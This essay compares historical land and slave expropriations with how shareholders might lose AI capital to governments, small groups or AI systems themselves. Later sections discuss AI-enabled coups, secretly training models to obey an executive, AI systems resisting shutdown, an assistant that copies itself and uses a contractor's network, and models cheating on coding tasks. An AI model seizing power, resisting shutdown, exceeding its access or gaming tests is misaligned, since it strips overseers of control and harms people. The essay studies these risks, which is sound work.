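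Historians support his account of the outcome but dispute some of the details. Nicholas Clements estimates that Aboriginal fighters killed more than 200 colonists between 1824 and 1831, a heavy loss for such a small colony. In 1830 the governor sent some 2,000 men in a line across the settled districts to drive out the remaining Aboriginal people, but the men captured only two. George Augustus Robinson, a government agent, persuaded far more to surrender by talking to them. Henry Reynolds argues that they believed they had made an agreement with Robinson and would eventually return home. Instead they went to Flinders Island, where most of them died, largely from respiratory disease.

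If Reynolds is right, negotiation was possible, but nothing forced the British to keep their side of the bargain. The Tasmanians also did not die out completely. Many people today descend from Aboriginal women who lived with seal hunters on the islands to the north, a population Assadi also mentions.

Labour may explain part of the difference between Tasmania and South Africa, though Assadi does not discuss it. The cattle stations of northern Australia relied on Aboriginal workers until the 1960s, and although settlers there also killed many people, far more communities survived on or near their land than in Tasmania. When equal pay became compulsory in 1968 and helicopters began to replace riders, many stations sent Aboriginal families away. Disease, climate and population also differed between these places, so labour cannot be the whole explanation.

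Assadi thinks total expropriation by a more advanced people has been rare. The Aztec royal family became Spanish nobles, and some Indian princes kept their lands throughout British rule. He also cites the Mongols, who planned to kill the Chinese and turn their fields into pasture until an adviser, Yelü Chucai, persuaded them to collect taxes instead.

These examples are less reassuring for people who live on property alone. The conquerors held back because the people they had conquered were useful to them. Chinese peasants worked and so could pay taxes, and local nobles helped foreign rulers govern. Assadi also accepts that taking part of a people's land can be profitable. He thinks it was economically rational, though not necessarily just, for Thomas Jefferson to press Native Americans to take up modern farming so that they would need perhaps a tenth of their land. South Africa's reserves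 made up a similar share of the land, but the policy there was meant to make people work for others rather than farm for themselves.

In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) thinks the closest precedent for the worst outcome of AI is the devastation of indigenous societies under colonialism. Until now, owners of capital have needed workers, and states have needed people to produce wealth and fight wars. If machines can do both, he argues, elites will have no reason to maintain public education or pay a basic income. He presents this as an unlikely extreme. South Africa's experience gives his reasoning some support, since the state treated people worse once employers no longer wanted them.

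### Enclosure in England

People arguing online about AI sometimes cite English enclosure as another case of an elite taking land from the majority. Villagers had long grazed animals and gathered fuel on common land, and many farmed scattered strips in open fields. Between about 1750 and 1850, Parliament passed several thousand acts that divided such land, roughly a fifth of England, into separate private farms. Approval depended on how much land the supporters owned, so a few large owners could outvote a whole village. Owners received a plot in exchange for their rights, but many poor families had used the commons only by custom and had no legal claim to compensation.

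Others reply that enclosure helped England feed a growing population and become the first industrial country, and that living standards eventually rose for every class. The economists Leander Heldring, James Robinson and Sebastian Vollmer found that enclosure raised crop yields but also made landownership more unequal.

The argument from growth is weaker for an AI economy. The descendants of villagers who lost their commons became better off mainly because industry needed workers and wages rose. If human labour earned little, even large growth would not benefit people without property through wages.

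### Why a voting majority left the land with its owners

By the early 1990s, neither the white government nor the ANC could defeat the other. The government still commanded the army and the civil service, while the ANC and its union allies could halt much of the economy. They negotiated a new constitution, and white leaders insisted that it protect property.

The result was section 25 of the final constitution of 1996, whose text appears in LawLibrary's *Expropriation Act, 2024* (2024). The state may expropriate property in the public interest, which includes land reform, but it must pay "just and equitable" compensation. The amount depends not only on market value but also on how the owner uses the property, how it was acquired, how much the state has invested in it and why the state wants it. People who lost land through racial laws can claim it back or receive other redress, but only if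 they lost it after 19 June 1913, the date of the Natives Land Act. This cutoff excluded nearly all the conquests that had given white settlers most of the country.

Legal protection cannot fully explain why the majority did not take more. The ANC won 62.7 per cent of the vote in 1994, short of the two-thirds needed to change section 25. But from 2004 to 2009 it held more than two-thirds of the seats in the National Assembly and controlled every province, and it still did not amend the section.

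The government chose to buy land from owners who wanted to sell. In 1994 it aimed to transfer 30 per cent of white-owned farmland within five years. It later moved the deadline to 2014, but by then it had transferred less than 10 per cent. Land reform usually received under 1 per cent of the national budget. According to Bizcommunity, the government set aside 559 million rand in 2025 to acquire and allocate 44,000 hectares. At that rate, buying the farmland that white individuals owned in 2017 would take about 600 years.

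One reason for this caution was fear of losing investment. The new government had inherited large debts and needed lenders and foreign companies, and Nelson Mandela had dropped his support for nationalisation before he took office. In the earlier model, S is the damage from frightening other owners, and it looked very high. The fear grew after 2000, when the government of neighbouring Zimbabwe seized most of that country's roughly 4,500 white-owned commercial farms. Farm output fell sharply and the economy shrank for years. Opponents of expropriation in South Africa still cite this example. The Citizen's *High Court showdown* (2026) quotes Kallie Kriel of AfriForum, a group that mainly represents Afrikaners, saying that the seizures hurt poor Zimbabweans as well as landowners.

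The other reason was food. White farmers typically ran their own farms, knew the buyers and had credit with the banks, so D, the output that would disappear with the owner, was much higher than for landlords in Japan or Ireland. Maseko (2026), in *The economics of the land question*, puts the cost of preparing a hectare for planting, including title, water rights, seed, fertiliser and fencing, at 40,000 to 60,000 rand. At that rate, settling 10,000 new farmers in their place on ten hectares each would cost 4 to 6 billion rand. Maseko says this amount would be needed every year for three years, which seems too much, since a farmer has to register the title and obtain the water rights only once. A government that took the land without paying for it would still face most of these costs.

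White farmers were therefore in a much stronger position than idle owners of AI capital would be. They were a small minority who had lost control of the state, but the country depended on their work.

### Who owns the land now

The government's 2017 land audit found that individuals owned about 37 million hectares of farmland, divided as follows. The population figures are official estimates for the same year. "Coloured" is the official South African term for people of mixed ancestry.

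| Group | Share of population (%) | Farmland owned by individuals (million hectares) | Share of that farmland (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black African | 81 | 1.3 | 4 |
| Coloured | 9 | 5.4 | 15 |
| White | 8 | 26.7 | 72 |
| Indian or Asian | 2 | 2.0 | 5 |
| Other and joint owners | – | 1.7 | 5 |

These figures cover only about 30 per cent of the country. The audit could not identify the people behind the companies and trusts that owned much of the rest, and the table leaves out state land and the former reserves. Maseko cites a 2017 estimate that about 17 million people live on communal land without registered titles, so they cannot sell it or borrow against it.

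The table leaves out private sales to Black buyers and claims settled in cash. Counting these, the agricultural economists Wandile Sihlobo and Johann Kirsten estimate that white farmers have given up about a quarter of the farmland they held in 1994. But the state has kept much of the land it bought. Bizcommunity reports that the state still holds about 2.5 million hectares under one programme that is supposed to transfer them to Black farmers.

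### The Expropriation Act

In 2021 the ANC tried to change section 25 so that the state could sometimes expropriate land without paying for it. Briefly News' *Ramaphosa's Legal Team Defends Expropriation Act in Western Cape High Court* notes that the amendment failed because the Democratic Alliance (DA) and the Economic Freedom Fighters (EFF) voted against it. The DA wanted to protect owners, while the EFF thought the amendment too weak because it wanted the state to take custody of all land.

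By then parliament was already considering an ordinary expropriation bill, which needed only a simple majority. Ngcukaitobi (2025), in *Expropriation Act*, says President Cyril Ramaphosa assented to the Expropriation Act on 22 December 2024 and that it was published on 24 January 2025, though he is usually said to have signed it in January. The act requires officials to try to buy the property on reasonable terms before expropriating it. If that fails, they must make an offer, explain how they calculated it and give the owner thirty days to object.

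Most of the controversy is about section 12(3), which lists cases where it may be just to pay nothing. They include land the owner has abandoned, land worth no more than the state has invested in it, and land the owner is not using and holds mainly in the hope that its price will rise. That last provision poses little threat to working farmers or to landlords who collect rent, but it treats one kind of passive owner as less deserving of payment.

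In August 2026 three judges of the Western Cape High Court heard five days of argument about the act. Ngwako Maenetje, for the president, said that paying nothing would be justified only in exceptional cases and that courts would have the final say. Mark Oppenheimer, for the Rule of Law Project, replied that "you cannot pay an amount of nothing", as Sunday Times' *Presidency defends ‘just and equitable’ standard in Expropriation Act* (2026) reports. AfriForum's lawyer argued that the courts would do little to protect ordinary owners. In Sunday Times' *Expropriation Act’s no compensation provisions undermine constitution* (2026), he says that about 400 authorities could use the act, that many officials would begin by asking whether they could offer nothing, and that challenging them would be slow and expensive.

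South African courts have been willing to protect owners. Moonstone's *SCA’s property rights ruling has lessons for new expropriation law* describes a company that bought land near Pretoria and spent much of the next twenty years trying to recover it from hundreds of occupiers. The company won an eviction order, but the city of Tshwane tried to expropriate the land instead of rehousing the occupiers. In May 2026 the Supreme Court of Appeal ruled that the city had no legal authority to expropriate it.

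White owners also have allies in government. The ANC lost its majority in 2024 and now governs in a coalition with the DA, which draws much of its support from white voters and is one of the parties challenging the act. The public works minister, Dean Macpherson, who would carry out the act, belongs to the DA. Bandla (2026), in *Macpherson quizzed about failure to file papers in Expropriation case*, reports that Macpherson took no position on the act's merits, and that one judge suspected the decision was political. South Africa also faces foreign pressure, with US President Donald Trump accusing it of using the act to seize Afrikaners' farms.

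The court had not yet given judgment when Maseko wrote about the case in late August 2026. Ramaphosa had not yet set a date for the act to take effect when Moonstone reported on the Tshwane ruling.

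## A government or small group backed by AI takes the shares

Unlike South Africa's white farmers, the shareholders of an AI economy would do no work that the country needed. A government, or a small group that relied on AI systems for force, could therefore take their shares and lose little by it. In this scenario, the AI systems obey whoever takes the shares and have no goals of their own.

### Most humans would not be owners

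The term "human owners" leaves out many people. Trammell and Patel note that 42 per cent of Americans held no stock in 2022, and that about a quarter have no wealth or owe more than they own. The table uses their 2023 figures for publicly traded stock held by American households. The last column compares each group's average holding with the average for all households.

| Households by wealth | Share of stock (%) | Average holding (all households = 1) |
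|---|---|---|
| Richest 1% | 54 | 54 |
| Next 9% | 39 | 4.3 |
| Next 40% | 6 | 0.15 |
| Poorest 50% | 1 | 0.02 |

If the government divided all this stock equally, the average household in the poorest half would have fifty times as much as before. Only the richest tenth would lose on average.

Ownership of AI capital is probably more concentrated than these figures suggest. Many young AI firms do not sell shares to the public, and Trammell and Patel say private firms have even fewer owners than public ones. The poorer half of Americans hold about half their wealth in their homes, and an ordinary house is no use to a robot factory. Most people in other countries own less than Americans do, and they cannot vote in the countries where the largest AI firms are based.

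Idle humans may therefore be the majority while the owners among them are a small minority, as landlords were. In the United States, 90 per cent of households hold 7 per cent of the stock, which is almost as unequal as landholding in Peru before 1969. People with few or no shares could vote to tax the owners or take their property. Trammell and Patel think that, as long as democracy lasts, this would be easier than it is today because the government would no longer have to let people keep most of their earnings to encourage hard work.

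### California's vote on a billionaire tax

In November 2026 Californians voted on Proposition 40, a one-off 5 per cent tax on the wealth of residents worth more than $1 billion. Supporters expected it to raise $100 billion, mostly for healthcare. Voters rejected it by 52.8 to 47.2 per cent, according to CalMatters' *California voters reject Prop. 40 billionaire tax* (2026). They also narrowly approved a measure that bans new state taxes on financial assets. Only another popular vote can undo that ban.

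The tax would have applied to around 250 people, as Dolan and Iyer report in *California voters reject one-time wealth tax on billionaires*. Supporters hoped it would raise $100 billion, which is an average of $400 million from each person taxed but only about $2,500 for each of California's 39 million residents. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin gave $102 million to the campaign against it. WFTV's *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback* says that one opposing committee raised more than $333 million. That was ten times what the supporters raised for their campaign, but only a third of 1 per cent of the revenue they hoped for from the tax.

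The billionaires had other advantages besides money. Governor Gavin Newsom and the California Teachers Association also opposed the tax, and Newsom warned that rich people would leave California and stop paying income tax there. CBS News' *California voters reject Prop. 40 billionaire wealth tax* cites a Stanford study which found that departing billionaires had already put about $540 billion beyond the tax's reach, and that the tax might raise only $30 billion. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Joseph Stiglitz supported the tax and said that California had attracted more venture funding since the proposal.

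When they rejected the wealth tax, Californians also extended a tax on individual incomes above $371,000, and at the same election voters in Washington and Colorado backed higher taxes on incomes above $1 million. Billionaires' threats to leave probably helped defeat the wealth tax, but such threats would be weaker in an AI economy. A data centre would stay in California if its owner moved to Florida, and the state could tax its profits whoever held the shares.

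Even if the tax had passed, the billionaires would have kept 95 per cent of their wealth. The vote is also weak evidence about how people would treat owners if hardly anyone could earn a wage.

### Borretti's argument that the state would lose nothing

In *No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass*, Fernando Borretti replies to people who hope that shares in AI companies will secure their future. He assumes that AI can do all mental and physical work at least as well as humans, and more cheaply. He pictures society as a pyramid, with machines doing the work at the bottom, a thin layer of shareholders in the middle, and the state enforcing property rights at the top. Aristocrats used to supply the army with officers, but machines could plan and fight wars and run the government, so neither the economy nor the state would have any use for shareholders.

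Borretti expects the shareholders to lose their property in a war. In his scenario, the state wants their factories, the shareholders go to court, and the state arrests them and takes their shares. By the next day, generals and members of Congress have replaced the board of an arms manufacturer, and the AI system that runs the company keeps building missiles.

Countries that respect property rights have generally done better than countries that confiscate wealth. Borretti thinks this is because people work less hard if they expect the state to steal the results. But an obedient AI system would accept its new owner and go "right back to work".

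If he is right, D in the earlier model is zero and S is close to it. Assadi expects AI systems that own property to be alarmed when humans lose theirs, but Borretti's AI systems own nothing, so they would not have that reason for alarm. Shareholders are less secure the more reliably AI systems obey whoever is legally in charge, because a taker then loses less by replacing the people in charge.

The argument is weaker for the years before full automation. AI firms still need engineers, who could resign, and investors, who would stop paying for data centres if they expected the state to seize them. A government that wants the machines built therefore has a reason to promise the owners security, though it has much less reason to keep that promise once it has the machines.

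AI capital also wears out faster than land. Trammell and Patel cite an estimate that specialised AI chips lose 30 per cent of their value each year, so seized chips would keep only about a third of their value after three years. The taker would have to keep replacing them. No country can yet make the most advanced chips without foreign equipment, so other governments could punish a seizure by withholding that equipment. They would lose this leverage if the taker's own machines could make everything at home.

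Borretti says he and his critics disagree mainly about whether the rich control the state. He thinks the rich have much less political power than people suppose. California's billionaires had enough power to win a vote. But Peru's landlords were powerful too, and Albertus thinks their power made them a target.

The United States has seized companies in wartime, but these cases only partly support Borretti. In 1944 soldiers carried the chairman of the retailer Montgomery Ward out of his office after he defied the government in a labour dispute. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. He ordered the companies' presidents to keep running the mills for the government, and they did, much like Borretti's AI systems. But the Supreme Court ruled that Truman had no authority to seize the mills, and he gave them back. Montgomery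 Ward also got its business back.

American owners did not risk losing their shares in either war, because the government wanted production to continue and could ensure that by giving orders. In an AI economy, a state that only needed missiles could also give orders and let shareholders keep their dividends. It would have a reason to take the shares only if it also wanted the income.

### How states could stop depending on citizens

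If Truman had ignored the Supreme Court, he would have needed officials and soldiers willing to ignore it too. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that states serve their citizens largely because they depend on their cooperation as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. States that needed educated workers and motivated soldiers had reasons to build schools and extend political rights.

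AI could remove each of these reasons. If AI firms produced most of the country's output, the state could fund itself by taxing their profits, and it would lose little revenue by neglecting its citizens' health or education. Soldiers and police officers can refuse orders, and a government that mistreats their families risks a mutiny. Machines would not pose this risk if the government controlled them reliably. The government could also use them to monitor people closely enough to stop a protest before it grew.

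Kulveit and colleagues do not assume that anyone plans this. A country that insists on human soldiers and officials may fall behind rivals that do not, and rulers may prefer AI officials, who cannot build up a following or object on grounds of conscience. Elections might continue while politicians relied on AI systems to recommend, write and explain laws, but citizens' votes would have less influence on what the government did.

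The closest existing example is the *rentier state*, which lives mainly on income such as oil revenue instead of taxing its people. Kulveit and colleagues say that such states can become more independent of their citizens and use the money to keep the elite and the army loyal. But rentier states do not always neglect ordinary people. Several Gulf monarchies pay for generous public services, and Norway, a democracy long before it found oil, has remained one. These countries still need people to run their ministries, courts and armies, so they don't show how a state would behave if it needed almost nobody.

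If the state stopped depending on its citizens, shareholders could no longer rely on human judges and police officers to defend their property, and people without shares would find it harder to put pressure on the government.

### Why being many may not help

The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that small groups act in their own interest more easily than large ones. If everyone in a large group shares the benefit, each member is tempted to let others do the work. In California, a billionaire could save hundreds of millions of dollars by helping to defeat the tax. An ordinary resident would have received the same healthcare whether or not she campaigned for it.

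Large groups can overcome this problem by rewarding members who help or punishing those who do not. Boycotts worked this way in Ireland's Land War because neighbours knew each other and needed each other's help. It is harder to see what would unite millions of idle people who did not work together.

A small group also gains far more per person than a large one. If the takers seize a share *s* of all wealth and divide it equally among a fraction *g* of the population, each recipient gets *s/g* times the average holding. If 99 per cent of the population share half of all wealth, each gets 0.5/0.99, or about half the average holding. If 0.1 per cent share it, each gets 0.5/0.001, or 500 times the average.

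Suppose each person considers the effort and risk of taking part as bad as losing one average holding. A member of the large group would lose by joining, even if success were certain, while a member of the small group would have a net gain worth 499 holdings.

In the past, a small group could rarely keep so much for itself because it had to reward the soldiers and officials it needed, as Peru's generals rewarded the army. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* warns that a few executives or officials could gain sole access to AI systems that can design weapons, plan strategy and carry out cyberattacks. In the example, if a coup needed only 0.1 per cent of the population instead of 1 per cent, each participant's gain would rise from 50 average holdings to 500.

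This arithmetic leaves out how much people need the money. Half an average holding could matter far more to someone who owns nothing than another fortune would to a billionaire. Poor people may therefore take large risks for a modest gain, as peasants did in Russia. The small group would also have many possible opponents, because nearly everyone outside it would lose if it succeeded, including other rich people and rival AI firms. To stop it, they would have to notice the attempt in time and agree on what to do.

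A small group might also share some of what it took with the majority. Using the American figures above, it could seize the 54 per cent of stock held by the richest households and give 10 of those percentage points to the poorest half. The poorest half's holdings would rise elevenfold, and the group would keep 44 per cent. Many of the people who gained shares would probably support this, but they would then depend on the group to respect their ownership, as Russia's peasants depended on the Soviet state.

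### Votes, courts and rival governments

Governments are still subject to elections and courts, and AI won't necessarily change this. Albertus's evidence suggests that landowners were usually safer under elected governments than under dictators. Courts are less dependable on their own. Truman obeyed the Supreme Court within hours, but most of Peru's bondholders remain unpaid despite victories in court.

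Competition between governments may give owners more protection. Investors can threaten to build their next data centre in another country, and Trammell and Patel show that faster growth would make this threat much more serious. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries and one raises its taxes, so he leaves his existing investments in place but reinvests all his income in the other. With a return of 5 per cent a year, he would take around a decade to have twice as much in the low-tax country as in the high-tax one, but with a return of 100 per cent he would take no more than a year.

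This would discourage governments from raising taxes, but it would do less to stop a sudden seizure, because the owners cannot move machines already in place. The competition between countries for capital might also end. Trammell and Patel warn that the country that attracts the most capital could outgrow the rest of the world combined, and other countries could then no longer punish it or offer its investors a safer place.

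### Whether AI systems would serve a coup

The LessWrong post *on owning galaxies* argues that property rights always depend on force and would not survive the arrival of a far more powerful AI. It questions whether a chief executive who had trained such an AI to obey him would step down just because the board had a legal right to dismiss him.

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, replied in the comments that the chief executive would find it hard to get such an AI. Companies such as OpenAI publish a *specification* of how their models should behave and train the models to follow it. To stage a coup, the executive would have to put his plan in that public document or secretly train the models on a different one. Secret training would need the cooperation of the people who train and test the models, probably for months, without any of them alerting the government. Alexander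 points out that several of OpenAI's earlier safety researchers criticised its chief executive, Sam Altman, and left to found competitors. The company would also need a large enough lead that no rival or government could stop it.

If the models instead followed a spec requiring them to serve their users and respect the law, today's property rights might carry over into the new economy. Alexander defends this as one possibility among many.

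One less confident reader objected that current models cheat on programming tasks, which suggests that training has not made them follow the spec reliably. Alexander agreed that no existing method works in every situation, but said that if humanity survives, somebody will have found one that does, and it might be this one. Another less confident reader suggested that an executive could have the models obey whatever document carried the company's digital signature, then replace the document at the last moment.

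Alexander's reply also does little to protect shareholders from expropriation by law. A model that followed national law would presumably carry out a statute transferring all AI shares to the state. Japan, Taiwan and Ireland all passed laws to take land from landlords, and a law-abiding AI system would have had no reason to refuse to help.

In the 2025 Astral Codex Ten post *Deliberative Alignment, And The Spec*, Alexander asked whose orders future AI systems would follow when orders conflicted. If the spec gave the chief executive the final say, he could stage a coup whenever he liked. A coup would be harder if the spec told the models to listen to the company's employees, because so many people would have to agree. A government might also demand the final say, and in an emergency somebody might write "follow the President" into the spec and never change it. Alexander worried that either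 company leaders or the executive branch would end up in charge.

In a later comment, Alexander argued that training AI systems to be good would be safer than letting a president control them, because people would have to get the training right only once, whereas under presidential control good people would have to win every struggle for power. He put the odds of the training working at about 60 to 40.

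He is less worried about poverty. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 415*, from January 2026, he calculates that if the economy grew a hundredfold, $25,000 in the stock market would become $2.5 million. People without savings could stay as well off as they are today if charity and government together redistributed 1 per cent of all wealth. American charities already redistribute about 2 per cent of income, and the government about 25 per cent. But he calls coups by AI executives and rule by a few rich people "serious concerns".

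Going by his figure of 1 per cent, even a selfish taker might leave people enough to live on. In the earlier model, the taker pays at most F + S. Even if F + S were only 1 per cent of the value of what it took, the taker could still find it worthwhile to pay enough to maintain today's living standards, provided that food, energy and housing had not become much more expensive. The payments would continue only while people could still cause that much trouble.

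## AI systems as the takers

AI systems might also take human property for themselves. They would need goals of their own and enough power to pursue them against the wishes of the people who built them. As workers, they would then be dispossessing their owners, much as Russian peasants dispossessed landlords in 1917.

### Whether humans would be the majority

There is no agreed way to count AI systems, whereas a census can count landlords and tenants. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a hypothetical AI assistant that offers to speed up a slow home internet connection. It makes seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and uses a cluster of small, cheap models to examine the network. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the house has been using a defence contractor's connection. The assistant and its copies could be counted as one actor,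 since they started out identical, or as eighteen, since each had its own task and memory.

The most obvious way to count AI systems is to count running copies. Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, counts AI systems that show enough of five traits, including stable goals, a consistent personality and the ability to learn. He thinks there could be hundreds of millions of these digital minds by the early 2030s and billions by 2050, though his estimates are uncertain by several orders of magnitude. Humans already number more than 8 billion, so humans could still be the majority in 2050. In his median case, most digital minds are virtual friends, personal secretaries and game characters, and relatively few are robots.

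The number of AI copies matters mainly if each copy gets a vote. Humans could then lose their majority very quickly, because anyone with enough chips could add voters. Without votes, the number is a poor guide to power. Shiller counts a model that keeps a hundred people company as a hundred minds, but it may have no more influence than a model that talks to one person.

If we count separate sets of goals instead, humans are probably an overwhelming majority. A million AI copies with the same goals behave more like one person than a million. Arbel and colleagues propose the *A-corp*, a new kind of company that humans would own and AI systems would run. Its AI managers would have reason to share control only with systems that had the same goals, since any others might misuse its money and computers. Each A-corp would therefore come to act as a single agent, however many copies worked for it.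 But the human majority would not make humans safer, because a few AI agents could coordinate more easily than billions of people, and each would gain more from a seizure.

AI systems would produce nearly all output, so they would have the leverage that tenants and miners once had, and could stop the economy by refusing to work.

Control of force probably matters most, since Russian peasants were the majority both when they took the land and when they lost it. If AI systems guarded the data centres as well as working in them, the guards might be copies of the workers, in which case owners who lost control of one would lose both. Humans who still controlled weapons and power stations would be much safer, even if they produced nothing.

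### When the property is the claimant

Unlike land, an AI system with goals might claim to own itself. Tenants who took an estate gained something worth about as much to them as it had been to the landlord. If an AI system freed itself, its owner would lose an asset that nobody else had acquired. The owner would keep at most the computers, which the system would need to run.

The nearest precedent is the emancipation of enslaved people, whom the law treated as property. What their owners received varied enormously.

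In 1789 the French colony of Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, had nearly 500,000 enslaved people and about 30,000 whites. The enslaved people rebelled in 1791, during the French Revolution. In 1793, when France was also at war with Britain and Spain, its commissioners abolished slavery in the colony, partly to win the rebels' support. Napoleon sent an army in 1802 to restore French control, but the former slaves defeated it, helped by yellow fever. Jean-Jacques Dessalines declared independence in 1804 and ordered the killing of most of the remaining French. By then the planters had lost their slaves and land, and many had died.

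Britain abolished slavery in most of its empire by an act of 1833 and set aside £20 million to compensate the owners, about 40 per cent of what the government spent in a year. This came to about £25 for each of some 800,000 enslaved people, probably a little under half their market price. The enslaved people received nothing, and most had to go on working for their former owners as "apprentices", largely without pay, until 1838. The planters also kept their land.

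British slave owners did better largely because they were expropriated by a parliament where they had allies, and because taxpayers bore the cost. The Irish landlords of 1903 had the same advantages. Still, a rising of perhaps 60,000 enslaved people in Jamaica at the end of 1831 helped persuade Parliament that slavery could not last.

Even the planters of Saint-Domingue eventually received some compensation. In 1825 French warships arrived off Haiti, and France demanded 150 million francs for the former colonists in return for recognising the country's independence. Haiti had to borrow to start paying, and France later reduced the total to 90 million. The planters could collect after twenty years because a powerful state still backed them. If AI systems controlled the armed forces, human owners would have no powerful state to back their claims.

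It would therefore matter a great deal whether AI systems gained their freedom before or after humans lost control, because a human legislature could compensate the owners or make the AI systems do so. Assadi wants to give AI systems property rights once they have goals that persist from one situation to the next. They could then refuse work, demand wages and own shares or land. On AXRP he accepts that people would no longer own the AI systems themselves, though they could still own land, computers and companies. His plan is meant to protect human property, but it would start by taking the AI systems, which would be some of the most valuable property, from their owners.

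Assadi suggests ways to soften the loss. The law could give the company that built an AI system a stake in it or a share of its wages, like the unpaid work that apprentices owed. Companies could also train AI systems to hand over their wages voluntarily. Filan asks why anyone would pay to build a worker that could keep its earnings, and Assadi replies that companies would build only the ones they trusted to pay. The shareholders' income would then depend on how well the training had worked.

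The comparison with slavery has limits. Enslaved people were human beings who suffered, and they had a right to freedom whatever the effect on property. It is unclear whether AI systems can suffer, and Shiller thinks most mainstream theories imply that current systems are not owed moral consideration. Slaveholders could force people to work but could not design what those people wanted, as AI developers try to do with their systems. Slaveholders also usually had better weapons than the people they enslaved, while AI systems might have better weapons than their owners.

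### The fear of being next

Assadi expects that AI systems with property of their own would not rob humans, for fear of being robbed next. On AXRP he imagines three grades of AI system, from A, the least capable, to C, the most capable. If the B and C systems robbed humans, the A systems would see that they were now the weakest group. They might go on strike or demand higher wages, which would hurt the C systems even if they were in no danger of being robbed.

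Barnett (2024), in *Clarifying two uses of "alignment"*, had already made a version of this argument based on old age. As better models appeared, AI systems would grow "old" and lose their jobs, so they would not want a custom of robbing those who can no longer work. A plan to seize the wealth of everyone over ninety would likewise alarm most people today. One commenter objected that a single AI system's theft would hardly affect the custom, so it might as well steal before the others did. Barnett replied that ordinary laws would deal with individual thieves, while robbing humans as a group would need a collective decision. This answers the objection only as long as somebody enforces those laws.

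Filan objects that the line between useful and useless owners is obvious. The A systems would either do useful work, in which case the others would want to keep them, or do none and lose their property along with the humans. Assadi answers that the A systems will one day be useless too, and will still own what they have saved. If they helped establish that useless owners can be robbed, they would be exposing themselves to the same treatment later.

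This fear disappears if AI systems never expect to become obsolete, perhaps because engineers keep upgrading them. Assadi asks why humans could not be upgraded too. Filan thinks AI systems would be easier to upgrade, because engineers could design them for it from the start. The fear would also disappear if one generation of AI systems learned to build successors that fully shared its goals, since it would have no reason to expect them to rob it. Assadi expects goals to keep drifting, because a model has no separate file of values that its makers could copy unchanged.

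Filan also doubts that people reason this way. Many people who worry about powerful AI still eat pigs, although by Assadi's logic they should want to discourage the strong from killing the weak. Assadi responds that animals do not observe a rule against killing either, and that most people have never thought about being at the mercy of something more intelligent, whereas every AI system would know that better ones were coming.

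One of the argument's conditions is that there are many AI systems with separate interests, because a single system that overtook everyone else would have nobody to fear. A single system could overtake everyone else if AI systems improved their own software so fast that each advance led quickly to the next. Assadi puts the chance of this at 5 to 10 per cent, because the supply of chips could not grow as quickly and the AI systems would have to generate all their own data.

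The AI systems must also be unable to act together. Bargains fail when one side hides information or cannot commit to keeping a promise, and Assadi expects AI systems to have these problems too, though less than humans do. They might jointly build another AI to enforce a treaty, but one party could hide a back door in it.

Finally, change must be gradual enough for humans and AI systems to share one system of property before the gap between them becomes very large. The Tasmanians and the settlers never shared one. Assadi points out that Amazon does not rob a man selling ice cream on a beach, though it is vastly more sophisticated than he is.

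The need for many AI systems raises the chance that at least one will try to expropriate somebody. On AXRP, Filan supposes that each has a 0.5 per cent chance of trying. If there were 200, acting independently, the chance that at least one would try is 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent, and a first attempt might make others more likely. Assadi shares this worry, but thinks the other systems might step in to protect the rules they all depend on. He puts the risk of an outcome such as human extinction or enslavement at roughly 5 to 10 per cent if people follow his advice, and perhaps twice that if they don't.

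### Whether expropriation stays confined

Assadi's main historical evidence is War Communism, but AI systems would be more likely to consider a taking limited to some owners. Such a taking need not frighten other owners for long, as Japan's land reform showed.

The closure of England's monasteries between 1536 and 1540 is an even closer match for Filan's useless owners. Critics had long accused the monks of idleness. Henry VIII's government took the land of some 800 religious houses, gave most of the monks pensions and sold much of the land to nobles and gentry. The buyers refused to give it back when Mary I restored Catholicism. The government later seized the endowments of chantries, which paid priests to pray for the dead, but ordinary landowners had little reason to think they would be next.

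The abolition of slavery in the United States was a far larger taking. In 1860 the market price of the country's enslaved people was around $3 billion, more than the value of all its railways and factories. Slaveholders received almost nothing, and in 1868 the Fourteenth Amendment ruled out compensation. Northern businessmen still continued to invest. The harm to the taker came from armed resistance, in a war that killed more than 600,000 soldiers.

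Expropriations of foreign firms also tend to be selective. Stephen Kobrin, a scholar of international business, studied more than 500 expropriations that developing countries carried out between 1960 and 1976. Most governments picked particular firms or industries, and they took fewer than 5 per cent of all foreign-owned firms. But takings can spread, as Peru's did from large estates to smaller farms and to banks and newspapers.

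Where expropriation stayed confined to one group, most other owners could tell that they would never belong to it. A squire's estate was not monastic land, and a Massachusetts mill owner had no slaves to lose. Haiti's 1805 constitution made the line explicit by declaring property sacred while barring nearly all whites from owning any.

If AI systems took property from everyone who had stopped working, any of them might be next, as Assadi says. But they could instead take it only from humans, and then none of them would be next, because an obsolete AI system does not become human. Assadi considers this possibility and thinks that alliances mixing humans with AI systems are at least as likely. The rivalries between today's countries and companies may well produce such alliances at first. But once the human members had little to contribute, their AI partners might get along better with one another.

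### Peace through trade

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, also want AI systems to have property rights, but their argument relies more on trade than on fear. They argue that present law pushes humans and AI systems towards conflict. Suppose a company owns a system whose goals overlap with its own by 40 per cent, and the company could replace it with one whose goals overlap by 80 per cent. The company has good reason to switch the first system off, and the system has good reason to prevent this. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither attacked.

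A promise not to attack would not solve this, because nobody would be left to enforce it after a successful attack. Salib and Goldstein hope that small contracts would work instead. For example, people might give AI systems computing power in exchange for a cure for a cancer. Billions of such deals would make peace more valuable to both sides than victory.

This can last only if humans still have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein argue that even if AI systems were better at every task, humans could keep a *comparative advantage*, meaning that they would give up less than a machine by doing certain jobs. Suppose that in an hour a machine can do research worth $1,000 or clean ten rooms, while a person can do research worth $1 or clean one room. Cleaning a room means giving up $100 of research for the machine but only $1 for the person, so both gain if the machine pays the person $20 to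 clean it.

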